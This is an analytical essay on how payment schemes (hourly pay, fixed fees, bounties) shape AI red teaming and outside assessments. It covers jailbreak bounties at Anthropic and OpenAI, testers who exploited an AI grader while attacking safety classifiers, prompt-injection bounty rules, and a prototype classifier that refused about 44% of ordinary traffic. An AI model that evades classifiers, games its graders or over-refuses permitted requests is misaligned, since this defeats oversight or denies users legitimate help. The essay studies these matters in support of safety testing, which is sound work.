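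A quota can turn an hourly wage into something close to a piece rate. If a contractor on $50 an hour has to complete ten conversations an hour to stay on a project, each conversation effectively pays $5, and the contractor has the same reason to use templates as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. Ganguli and colleagues consulted content moderation professionals, who warned that quotas add to the stress of handling harmful material and advised paying for time. Anthropic followed that advice for the people who reviewed the attacks, paying them at least $20 an hour.

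The red teaming described in *I Work in Hollywood* includes generating violent and sexual content. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of work carries risks that content moderation does not, because red teamers play malicious users and help create the material instead of only viewing it. The paper cites reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red teamers. Many testers are not employees, so they may lack benefits that would make treatment affordable, and confidentiality rules can prevent them from talking about what they have seen.

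Anthropic's workers were much more positive. Ganguli and colleagues collected 49 survey responses from a pool of 15 reviewers, whose ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 averaged 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive". These reviewers were paid by the hour, could preview a conversation and skip it, and were in regular contact with the research team. A contractor with less support might feel differently about the same material.

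Contractors who need the money may find it hard to refuse a disturbing project. Futurism cites a study in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year. Mercor told red teamers in a January 2026 notice that their pay would depend partly on how sensitive the material was. A higher rate compensates people for a real burden, but it is also likely to attract the people who most need the money.

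### Paying for a search that finds nothing

The main advantage of hourly pay is that a developer can assign testers to any area it chooses, including areas that bounty hunters would avoid because they would probably find nothing there. Claru tells its hourly testers that unsuccessful attempts "still provide valuable negative evidence" and has them log every test.

How well this works depends on the instructions. In *Organization Matters*, an employee of a large social media company described a team of four who each monitored a separate list of keywords. Their discussions stayed on those keywords and had no broader goal. Another tester, from an outside firm, recalled leaders angrily ordering the attacks to stop because they wanted the defending team to win. In both cases, the managers' priorities limited what the testers could find.

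Mercor's *AI Red Team Security Engineer* requires testers to follow taxonomies and playbooks to keep their work consistent, which makes it easier to compare one model with the next. But testers who follow a fixed list are less likely to find new kinds of attacks. When Anthropic's reviewers sorted crowdworkers' attacks into 20 categories, they often chose "Other", so testers working strictly from that list would have had no reason to try some of those attacks. A developer could set aside part of each tester's paid time for searching without a list.

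The arithmetic from the 40-hour example also applies to a search that finds nothing. If testers spend 600 hours looking for severe failures and find none, the developer can be about 95% confident that equally skilled testers using similar methods would find severe failures less than once every 200 hours. At $90 an hour, that knowledge costs $54,000. A bounty programme that received no reports would pay out nothing, but the developer wouldn't know whether testers had searched for 600 hours or not at all.

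The calculation assumes that the testers were searching the whole time. If they were idle or careless for half of it, the same result rules out only a rate above one in 100 hours. Slack effort is a more serious problem for unsuccessful searches than for successful ones, because a developer can check a reported failure by reproducing it, regardless of how hard the tester worked, while the value of a report of no failures depends entirely on how well the testers searched.

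Logs of testers' conversations help because they show idle hours and repeated templates. It is harder to tell from them whether a tester searched thoughtfully or just kept busy, and AI tools now make it easier to look busy. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes how several contractors who reviewed prompts for OpenAI reportedly lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors were auditing them for this. The article isn't about red teaming, where using AI to generate attacks may be legitimate, but a developer that pays $90 an hour for human judgement has the same interest in checking that the work reflects it.

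Supervision also raises the cost of testing. If a quality lead paid $100 an hour oversees five testers each paid $77 an hour, the midpoint of Mercor's range, each hour of testing costs another $20, or about 26% more. That may be worth paying when a missed failure could be severe, but it is harder to justify for routine checks.

The prospect of more work gives hourly testers a reason to make an effort. Someone dismissed halfway through Trajectory Labs' two-month contract would lose roughly $8,700 to $13,900 in pay. But the effect depends on how managers judge performance. If they renew contracts for the testers who report the most failures, testers will look for easy ones, just as they would under a flat bounty. To avoid this, managers would need a way to recognise thorough work and reward it even when it finds nothing.

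A developer could check testers' thoroughness by planting faults, as Ho and colleagues did when they put 20 typos into an article for proofreading. It could give testers a version of a model with ten known failures and count how many they report. A report that lists no other failures deserves some trust if the testers find eight of the ten, but very little if they find two. The test has to be a surprise, or testers will work hard only when they expect one. It measures thoroughness better than originality, since the developer can plant only the kinds of failure it already knows about.

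## What does a fixed fee buy, and does it affect independence?

With a fixed fee, the tester and the developer both know the payment in advance. Unlike an hourly wage, the fee doesn't grow if the work takes longer, so a tester who cared only about this payment would do the least work that counted as finishing.

Many testers do more than that out of curiosity or professional pride, or because they hope for another invitation. Suppose the next exercise would pay a tester $2,000 for ten hours, which is $1,400 more than they could earn elsewhere at $60 an hour. An extra unpaid hour now is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an invitation by more than about 4.3 percentage points. If the invitation would lead to four such exercises, an increase of 1.1 points is enough. But the extra hour only helps if the developer notices it, and the developer mostly sees the report. The tester may do better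 to spend that hour polishing the report than searching somewhere that will probably turn up nothing.

Fixed fees suit work where the developer wants an expert's judgement and can't specify the answer in advance. OpenAI, for example, has asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a model trained to answer any request, and to score how much it would help an expert compared with a novice. The fee is the same whether or not the answer is alarming. A fixed fee is more likely to produce a thin report when neither side gains much from another week of searching. This happens when nobody has set out what the work should include, the tester expects no further invitations, and the developer mainly wants to be able to say that outsiders tested the model.

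### What OpenAI and two research teams paid for

In 2023 OpenAI invited experts in fields from chemistry to child safety to join its Red Teaming Network, a pool of people it could call on for testing. In the open call, which closed that December, OpenAI promised to compensate members for "time spent on red teaming projects" but gave no rate. It offered no retainer, so the arrangement was closer to occasional hourly work than to a stipend for being available. Members might contribute as little as 5 to 10 hours a year, which would earn them $450 to $900 at the $90 median hourly rate for advertised red teaming jobs.

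Few experts would depend on such a sum, and the hope of earning it again is a weak motive. OpenAI said it would choose members to fit each project and emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns, so someone who did excellent work might still not be invited again. The work was also subject to non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI has published many of its red teamers' findings, but a tester whose best finding stays confidential can't use it to impress anyone else.

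Small projects make it easier to recruit people with other jobs. A doctor who would never become a full-time tester might agree to five hours of testing. Pendse and colleagues argue that project and contract work lets developers assemble a more diverse group of red teamers, who may find more of the unexpected faults that depend on context.

Kim and colleagues needed participants who could draw on the prejudice they had faced as graduates of regional universities to work out how to expose it in chatbots. They paid participants $38 per session, and because each session had a set length, participants had little to gain from rushing. Paying for each biased answer would have rewarded participants for drawing out more insults against people like themselves, an ethical problem that the fixed fee avoided. The team also screened applicants for symptoms of trauma and gave the seven it excluded on those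 grounds information about counselling.

Lin and colleagues paid professionals $2,000 each to attack a university network of about 8,000 machines. The target was not an AI system, but the results can still show how skilled people behave when extra findings earn them nothing.

The participants don't seem to have done the minimum. They kept submitting findings throughout their allotted time, and each found at least one critical vulnerability. Of their 71 submissions, 69 were valid, perhaps because a flat fee gives nobody a reason to submit weak findings to raise their count. The valid submissions covered 49 different vulnerabilities, at about $408 per vulnerability. A bounty that paid only for the first report of each vulnerability would have paid nothing for about 20 of the valid submissions.

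Lin and colleagues, however, had asked participants for at least ten hours and were recording their screens, so idleness would have been easy to spot. They also had no comparison group that was paid differently. The study therefore gives a developer little reason to expect the same diligence from an expert hired to work unobserved for a month.

The flat fee also meant that the highest and lowest scorers both received $2,000, although the highest earned more than four times as many points on a scale that combined severity and technical difficulty. Someone who expects to score highest would probably prefer a bounty. Paying for longer hours might not have helped much, since the time participants spent actively typing did not correlate with their success. But that measure excludes time spent reading or waiting for a scan, and ten people are too few to settle the question.

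### Pay and unwelcome results

The prospect of future work encourages effort, but it also gives testers a reason to please the developer. In the example above, four more exercises are worth $5,600 to the tester. A report that cut the chance of getting them from 90% to 50% would cost the tester $2,240 on average, which is more than the fee for writing it.

Many findings carry no such risk. A developer that hires someone to break a safeguard before release should be glad to learn that it breaks. Findings are awkward when they would delay a launch, contradict a public safety claim or embarrass the manager who commissioned the test. The outside tester in *Organization Matters* ran into this problem when the client ordered a stop to the attacks it was paying for.

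Two proposals for testing safeguards would give testers a financial reason to find faults. Both concern safety cases, structured arguments that an AI system is unlikely to cause serious harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) recommends using outside red teamers, tying part of their pay to finding flaws, and giving them no stock options in the developer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes hypothetical contractors who earn a flat wage plus a bonus for showing that the risk is higher. It also says they should hold no equity, because testers who stand to gain from a model's release have a reason to test it less thoroughly. Neither proposal includes data on how testers behave under such contracts.

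OpenAI has a different rule for the outside organisations that assess its models. It said in 2025 that it offers all of them compensation, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Both approaches can be sensible. A developer can test a reported jailbreak by rerunning it, so a bonus is unlikely to lead to false reports, but it can't check an expert's opinion of how dangerous a model is in the same way. If the expert would have earned more by giving a warning, outsiders would have good reason to discount it.

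An assessor may also be candid with the developer while the public learns very little. Assessors must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work, according to contract excerpts the company has published. OpenAI describes this as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors have published reports after getting approval. But the requirement lets OpenAI influence how much of an unfavorable finding becomes public, whether or not it paid for the assessment.

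### Who pays the outside assessors?

Developers have recently begun to give some outside assessors much deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* named three organisations the company was working with: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and the consultancy Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Besides red teaming, these organisations review companies' own tests and arguments, but the question of who pays them is the same.

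| Assessor | Developer | Does the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Yes |
| METR | Anthropic and OpenAI | Not for evaluations, by METR's account, but developers have provided access and tokens |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Not confirmed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Not confirmed |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not confirmed |

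Given its 2025 policy, OpenAI probably offered money to Apollo Research and Goodfire, but either could have declined it.

Accenture is the clearest case of a paid assessor. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would pay the firm to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. A fee doesn't necessarily create dependence. Accenture is large enough to easily survive losing this contract, whereas a ten-person nonprofit might have to close if its main client left. But the Accenture staff who manage the contract may still want to renew it.

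METR's position is stricter. Its founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR had "to date" accepted no payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations. METR is funded by donations, and it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of those companies. It does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units developers use to measure and charge for a model's use. OpenAI counts subsidised use of its models as compensation, so by that definition METR receives some compensation.

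METR has criticised the companies that give it access. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in light of later evidence, but said it would probably have disagreed on the original evidence alone. One review can't show that METR was candid because it refused payment, since a paid assessor with a reputation to protect might have written the same thing.

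Refusing payment also didn't give METR control over what it could publish. Anthropic could redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could share its overall conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but can't check the reasoning for themselves.

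Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms for a pilot with OpenAI. For six weeks from early December 2026, its staff are to examine how well OpenAI tests its models for faults such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the lab nor its staff will take payment. However, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

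Transluce and OpenAI also plan a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce therefore has something to lose if the pilot goes badly, even without a fee, because another organisation could get that access instead. It has tried to limit the problem by promising to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Apollo has also done joint research with OpenAI on some of the problems it will now assess, and that relationship could influence its judgement whether or not it receives a fee.

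### Other funders have interests too

An assessor that takes no money from developers needs another source of funding. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. At the $90 hourly median for red teamers, their time alone would cost about $374,000. Barnes writes that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff because it needs people who understand the latest safety research.

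Donors who fund research on the dangers of AI probably already believe that the dangers are serious, so an assessor that kept finding little to worry about might struggle to raise more money. METR's *Why donate?* argues that independent funding has let METR pursue the most promising research and has helped keep that research accurate. A sceptic could reply that METR has replaced pressure to reassure with pressure to alarm. METR partly addresses this by relying on a wide range of donors, since no single donor can easily dictate a result, but donors who share a belief may together exert much the same pressure as a single donor would.

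Developers' money also reaches academic research less directly. Lin and colleagues, who ran some of their AI agents on OpenAI's models, received support from a Stanford institute and an unrestricted gift from OpenAI. They disclosed the gift, and it isn't evidence that their results are biased. But a rule against accepting fees for evaluations would not have covered it.

An individual assessor who spends months inside an AI company might also want a job there, at a salary that a nonprofit can't match. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which presumably address this temptation.

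If developers all paid into a common fund and an independent body chose the assessors, a company could not punish a critical report by withholding the next fee. Government funding could also prevent this, though a government that wants its national AI industry to succeed has a stake in the results too. Neither arrangement would help much if the developer could still choose its assessors or decide what they see. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) notes that companies don't have to answer researchers who apply for access, and that applicants without good connections may never hear back.

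## What do bounties for AI failures reward, and what do they leave out?

Bounty programs guide testers with published rules instead of supervision. The developer will hear about failures the rules don't cover only if someone has a reason other than the bounty to report them.

Companies have long used bounties to persuade outsiders to report software flaws instead of exploiting them, but bounties for flaws in how AI models behave are much newer. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an earlier invite-only scheme for its public models, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) slightly overstated the case in reporting that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. Such payments were still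 rare a year later. The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed only Anthropic as paying for jailbreaks.

### Which failures count

Most bounties open to the public still exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty mainly concerns agents. It accepts reports of prompt injection, agents taking harmful actions, models revealing proprietary information about their reasoning, and ways to get around account restrictions such as bans. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gives the top reward as $7,500, compared with $100,000 in the company's separate bounty for security flaws. Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the security maximum has since gone up again.

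Google opened a dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope. A prompt injection can still earn a reward if it makes a Google product take a harmful action or leak a user's private data, so Google pays for the consequence rather than the technique. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the top reward at $30,000 rather than $20,000, probably because it includes bonuses. By the time the programme opened, Google had paid more than $430,000 for findings in its AI products under earlier rules that also excluded jailbreaks. The exclusion was still in force in mid-2026, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

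Developers have a practical reason for this. A company can usually fix a software flaw, pay the tester once and close the report, but a jailbreak may have endless variants, as the DEF CON organisers found. OpenAI will consider a report outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and the tester can suggest discrete steps to fix it. A severe failure that nobody knows how to fix therefore has a weaker claim to payment than a smaller one with an obvious fix.

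The rules also leave out many failures that don't involve attackers. The tester who got OLMo to summarise an imaginary Nevada law won the grand prize at DEF CON, but would probably earn nothing for a similar finding about Gemini or Claude. Google's programme excludes hallucinations, in which a model makes up facts, and so does the public security policy that Anthropic published in May 2026. The prejudice that Korean graduates exposed in chatbots would probably not qualify either. Anthropic asks people to email it about jailbreaks and other safety problems, but the policy doesn't promise payment.

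Some in-scope findings earn nothing because the developer already knew about them. Google (2023) included this rule in its original criteria for AI reports. Red teamers can sensibly respond by testing newly released features, which the company has had less time to examine. Anthropic's policy reduces this incentive by treating features in preview or beta as "non-core" for their first month, which presumably lowers the reward.

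### How severe and how reliable a finding must be

OpenAI requires prompt injections to work at least half the time. If it tested each reported attack ten times and required at least five successes, an attack that really works half the time would fail about 38% of the time, while one that works 70% of the time would fail only about 5% of the time. Testers therefore have a reason to keep improving an attack they have already found, which makes the fault easier to reproduce but leaves less time to look for others. They may never report an attack that works one time in ten, though a criminal who tried it on 10,000 people's agents could expect to hijack about 1,000.

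In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of a more detailed scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, and it opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can report such jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model. The scale has five levels, from informational to critical. A jailbreak's level depends on how much it adds to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could discover it.

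Anthropic didn't announce rewards alongside the scale, and it would be an awkward basis for them. A jailbreak gets the top score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work. That is a reasonable way to measure danger, but a bounty based on it would pay less, other things being equal, for the findings that take testers the most work. It would also reward speed, because a jailbreak's rating can fall as other tools improve. A jailbreak that helps a model find a software flaw no other tool can detect could rate as severe, but its rating would drop to zero once ordinary scanners could find the same flaw.

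Developers also set standards of proof to protect triage staff. Anthropic's security policy requires a working demonstration of each flaw and lets the company close theoretical reports written by AI. Google froze its bounty for open-source software in 2026. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes technology companies flooded with poorly researched AI-written reports, which make real vulnerabilities harder to spot.

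### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's biology bounty pays for the jailbreaks that its public programme excludes. Testers look for a single prompt that gets a model, in a fresh conversation, to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. OpenAI first tried this with ChatGPT agent and kept the same rewards in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). It changed the terms in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and again in a July announcement that made the bounty permanent.

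| Round | Model | Questions | Reward for one universal jailbreak | Reward for using several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 5 | $25,000 | None |
| July 2026 onward | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Not stated | $50,000 | None stated |

If a jailbreak had an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, halving the number of questions from ten to five would raise its chance of answering them all from about 11% to about 33%. But some questions are much harder than others. In a similar bounty run by Anthropic, only four reports got past the safeguards on the most resistant of ten questions, while more than 30 did so on the easiest (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). If OpenAI kept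 its five hardest questions, the newer challenge may be no easier than the old one.

The $10,000 reward was for the first team to answer every question using more than one prompt. Without that reward, a tester who needs three prompts to answer all five questions can only hope for one of the smaller awards that OpenAI may make for partial success. This steers testers toward a single method that works on every question. But a real attacker could use any number of prompts, so a collection of narrow jailbreaks can be dangerous too.

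The permanent programme gives testers more reason to spend time learning. Someone who spends weeks studying GPT-5.6's safeguards may be able to use that knowledge on a later model, whereas much of that effort could be wasted in a bounty that closes after two or three months. OpenAI accepts applications on a rolling basis and expects to change the models in scope over time (OpenAI, 2026).

Applicants to the programme give their affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds, the agreement covered prompts, the model's answers, findings and all communications. This helps keep dangerous material private, but because testers can't publish, money has to be a larger part of their reason for taking part. Anthropic's policy for ordinary security flaws is less restrictive, since researchers may publish once they have the company's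 written confirmation.

### One prize and fifty testers

The GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds promised the main reward only to the first finder, which lowers each tester's expected earnings because someone else may succeed first. Suppose 50 equally skilled people compete for one $25,000 prize, and each has an independent 2% chance of finding a qualifying jailbreak. A tester with no competitors would expect to earn 2% of $25,000, or $500. With 50 testers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%, so the developer expects to pay about $15,900. That works out to about $318 per tester, $182 less than a tester would expect without competitors.

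At the $90 median rate for hourly red teaming, $318 is about three and a half hours' pay. Anyone who expects the search to take longer and cares only about expected pay should prefer the hourly job if they can get it.

Doubling the prize to $50,000 doubles each tester's expected pay to $636 if the same 50 people take part and search just as hard. But a bigger prize will probably attract more people. Each tester would expect about $434 if 100 took part and about $317 if 150 did, which is no better than before the prize doubled. With 150 testers, the developer would gain because the chance of at least one success would rise from 64% to 95%, but its expected bill would triple to about $47,600.

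Real testers differ in skill, which lowers most testers' expected winnings. Suppose an expert with a 50% chance of success joins 49 of the original testers in competing for the $25,000, and always finishes first when successful. The expert would win $12,500 on average, and each of the others only about $160. Testers who suspect they are competing against such an expert may decide not to enter.

Vetting reduces this competition. If OpenAI admitted 50 of 100 equally skilled applicants to the $25,000 contest, each participant's expected pay would rise from about $217 to $318, but the chance that anyone succeeds would fall from 87% to 64%. That chance falls less if OpenAI can identify the better testers, but it is likely to turn away talented people who have no track record.

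The first-finder rule also encourages testers to submit quickly and keep promising ideas to themselves. It makes sense in security programmes, where the company learns little from a second report of the same flaw. Under its security policy, Anthropic pays for the first report it can fully reproduce, and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same cause. The GPT-5 bounty went further by promising $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of any kind. A second tester who submitted a completely different one would have revealed a new weakness but had no guaranteed reward. OpenAI's July announcement of the $50,000 reward doesn't specify whether only the first finder can receive it.

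Partial awards could make up for some of this if testers knew their value. Suppose each tester in the example also had a 20% chance of answering most of the questions. A guaranteed $2,000 for doing so would add $400 to expected pay, more than the $318 from the main prize. OpenAI gives smaller awards at its own discretion and doesn't publish the amounts, so a cautious tester might count them as worth nothing, and OpenAI may end up paying them without getting any extra effort in return.

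### What Anthropic got for its money

Sharma and colleagues tested a set of classifiers, programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Anthropic received 800 applications to attack a prototype and invited 405 people, chosen for their available time, experience and ethical judgement. The researchers counted 183 of them as active. Participants had about two months to find one jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the model answered.

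None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, but Anthropic paid $95,000 because its scale rewarded partial success. Nearly $3,000 of this went to testers for completing surveys about their hours, at $50 a response. The remaining $92,000 works out at about $19.50 an hour for an estimated 4,720 hours. The 90% confidence interval for the hours is 3,242 to 7,417, so the true average could plausibly be from $12 to $28 an hour. At today's median rate of $90 an hour, the same amount of testing would have cost about $425,000.

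This was cheap for Anthropic, but an hour of testing under a bounty may not be worth the same as a supervised hour. Testers chose their own methods, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that they had mainly exploited the grading instead of getting round the classifiers. The best testers earned their money this way, which Anthropic hadn't intended. An AI grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and counted it as a success if it scored at least half as well. Nine reports passed on more than six questions, but none passed on more than five when the researchers required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of result when an employer pays for a score that only partly reflects what it wants.

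One report appeared to contain answers to all ten questions, but the classifiers had worked, and the cause was a mistake in how Anthropic had deployed the system. The finding was still valuable because the same mistake in the public product would have let dangerous text through. A bounty that paid only for defeating the classifiers would have given testers no reason to report the mistake.

Anthropic then ran a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025 with an updated system and eight questions about chemical weapons. There was no prize at first, but on the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

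| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Average per hour | About $20 | About $15 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Two of them won the advertised prizes. The other two weren't entitled to anything under the rules, but Anthropic gave them a combined $25,000 in recognition of their effort. The remaining 335 participants earned nothing, so the $15 average describes hardly anyone's pay.

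The challenge produced a universal jailbreak with fewer hours and less money than the private bounty, but this is weak evidence about which form of pay works better, because the two differed in other ways. The prototype in the private bounty was so strict that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, while the updated system in the challenge refused very few extra requests. Participants in the challenge also got immediate feedback from an automated grader. The breakthroughs came after Anthropic announced the prizes, but by then participants had also had more time to practise.

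Anthropic has since changed what it pays for. In May 2025 it raised the maximum reward to $25,000, and when the round ended it moved participants into a continuing invite-only programme (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version with a maximum of $35,000. This version pays more than before for universal jailbreaks and less for those that answer only a few questions. It also adds a 5% bonus for each answer that reaches at least 75% of the detail an unguarded model would give. Across eight questions, these bonuses could raise a reward by up to about 48%. Under the old rules, testers had no reason to improve an answer once it passed the halfway mark.

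The programme had also attracted people who seemed to want free use of the model more than a bounty. Cunningham and colleagues therefore stopped handing out general credits and instead gave testers access to a dedicated version of the model. When counting attempts, they left out users whose requests the classifiers had refused no more than 5% of the time, since those users probably weren't trying to break anything.

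Under the new rules, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that answered more than five of the eight questions, and no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the system is secure. Bounty hunters had also found no universal jailbreak in an earlier version, and experts working outside the bounty then found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paper doesn't say what those experts earned, so their success could have come from greater skill, better tools or different pay.

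### Are the payouts too low?

The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that developers' safety bounties are too narrow and reveal too little about their decisions. It cites as evidence that OpenAI had rewarded only six findings and that its average payout over the previous three months was $250. These figures describe the public Safety Bug Bounty, not the biology bounty, which offered $25,000 for a single success at the time. Since the public programme's minimum payout is $250, every reward in those three months must have been the minimum.

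The six rewards may have come in less than four months. The post says the programme began in July 2025, which would make six very few, but OpenAI opened it to the public only in March 2026. Quinn counted two rewards, averaging $500, within days of that launch. The post also treats the GPT-5.5 biology bounty as current, so its author probably wrote it before OpenAI replaced those terms in July 2026.

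A low average isn't strong evidence of unfairness either. OpenAI's security bounty offered up to $100,000 in March 2026, but its average payout over three months was about $591. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the security programme had by then rewarded 409 vulnerabilities in about three years, or nearly 12 a month. Most accepted findings in both programmes were evidently minor, and the maximum is a poor guide to what a typical finder will earn.

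The post's author thinks the most likely explanation for the small number of rewards is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. The other possibilities are that too few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly to save money. The published figures can't show which explanation is right because they don't include the number of reports or the hours spent producing them.

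The author also objects to the 50% reliability threshold because a rare failure can still do great harm. The objection is sound, but the programme's detailed rules, which the post quotes, allow less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. Testers must still spend their own time gathering the extra proof and guess whether OpenAI will think the impact high enough.

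One proposed remedy is for developers to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons. In a version of this at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues gave testers sample questions and the criteria for grading answers, and found that submissions improved. Clear criteria also help testers avoid work that can't earn anything, though they make it easier to aim for a high score instead of a dangerous finding.

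The author also suggests opening more programmes to the public and using AI to grade the extra reports. Sharma and colleagues' testers showed how people can exploit such a grader when money depends on it. Graders also make mistakes when nobody is trying to exploit them. In the public challenge, Anthropic's grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic later estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. That share is small, but with $20,000 at stake, Anthropic still had to regrade the submissions of two people who had fallen one question short.

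OpenAI has since dealt with two of the post's complaints about the biology bounty by making it permanent and doubling the reward, but it hasn't become more open about the results. It didn't say in its July announcement whether anyone had won in the earlier rounds, so outsiders can't tell whether it raised the reward because testers kept failing or because it wanted more people to try. OpenAI could do as Anthropic did in 2025 and publish the number of testers, their estimated hours and the number of awards without revealing any prompts.

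## Do larger bounties bring more serious findings or only more reports?

OpenAI doubled its reward for universal jailbreaks in July 2026, and Anthropic's maximum reward has more than doubled since 2024. The models and rules also changed in both programmes, so it is hard to tell what effect the extra money had. The best evidence comes from a bounty for ordinary software flaws. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main programme, which covers its websites and applications, from $31,337 to $101,010. The rates had barely changed since 2013. Wang and colleagues, all of whom list a Google affiliation, compared the bugs reported before and after the increase.

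### What Google got for tripling its top reward

Google sorts its products into tiers by how much harm a flaw in them could do, with the most sensitive in Tier 0. Until July 2024, a researcher who found a way to run code on Google's servers could earn $31,337 in any of the top three tiers. Google then raised the maximum reward to $101,010 in Tiers 0 and 1 and $75,000 in Tier 2, but left it between $1,337 and $5,000 for the least important products.

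The data cover 957 confirmed vulnerabilities that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. Wang and colleagues merged duplicates and removed bugs from special events and grants. They compared the data with 367 bugs from two Google programmes whose reward tables did not change, one for abuse of Google's products and one for its open-source software. They stopped at the end of 2024 because other companies raised their rewards in 2025 and AI tools for bug hunting became popular.

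The study measures how strongly researchers responded to rewards using *elasticity*, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the reward. An elasticity of 1 means that the number of bugs rises in proportion to the reward, and an elasticity below 1 means that it rises more slowly.

| | Bugs per month, before and after | Average reward paid, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
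|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 → 48.3 (+37%) | $1,507 → $4,175 (+177%) | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Tier 0 bugs | 0.33 → 3.33 (+900%) | $7,417 → $16,626 (+124%) | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| Programmes with unchanged rewards | 14.9 → 16.5 (+11%) | $1,783 → $3,142 (+76%) | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

For all bugs, the elasticity was 0.21 (37 divided by 177), so doubling the average reward would go with about 21% more bugs. The elasticity was 0.24 for bugs that reviewers rated high or critical in severity, and 1.34 for those they marked as having exceptional merit. In an earlier version of the paper, these last two figures were 0.26 and 2.16, so the estimate for exceptional merit isn't very stable.

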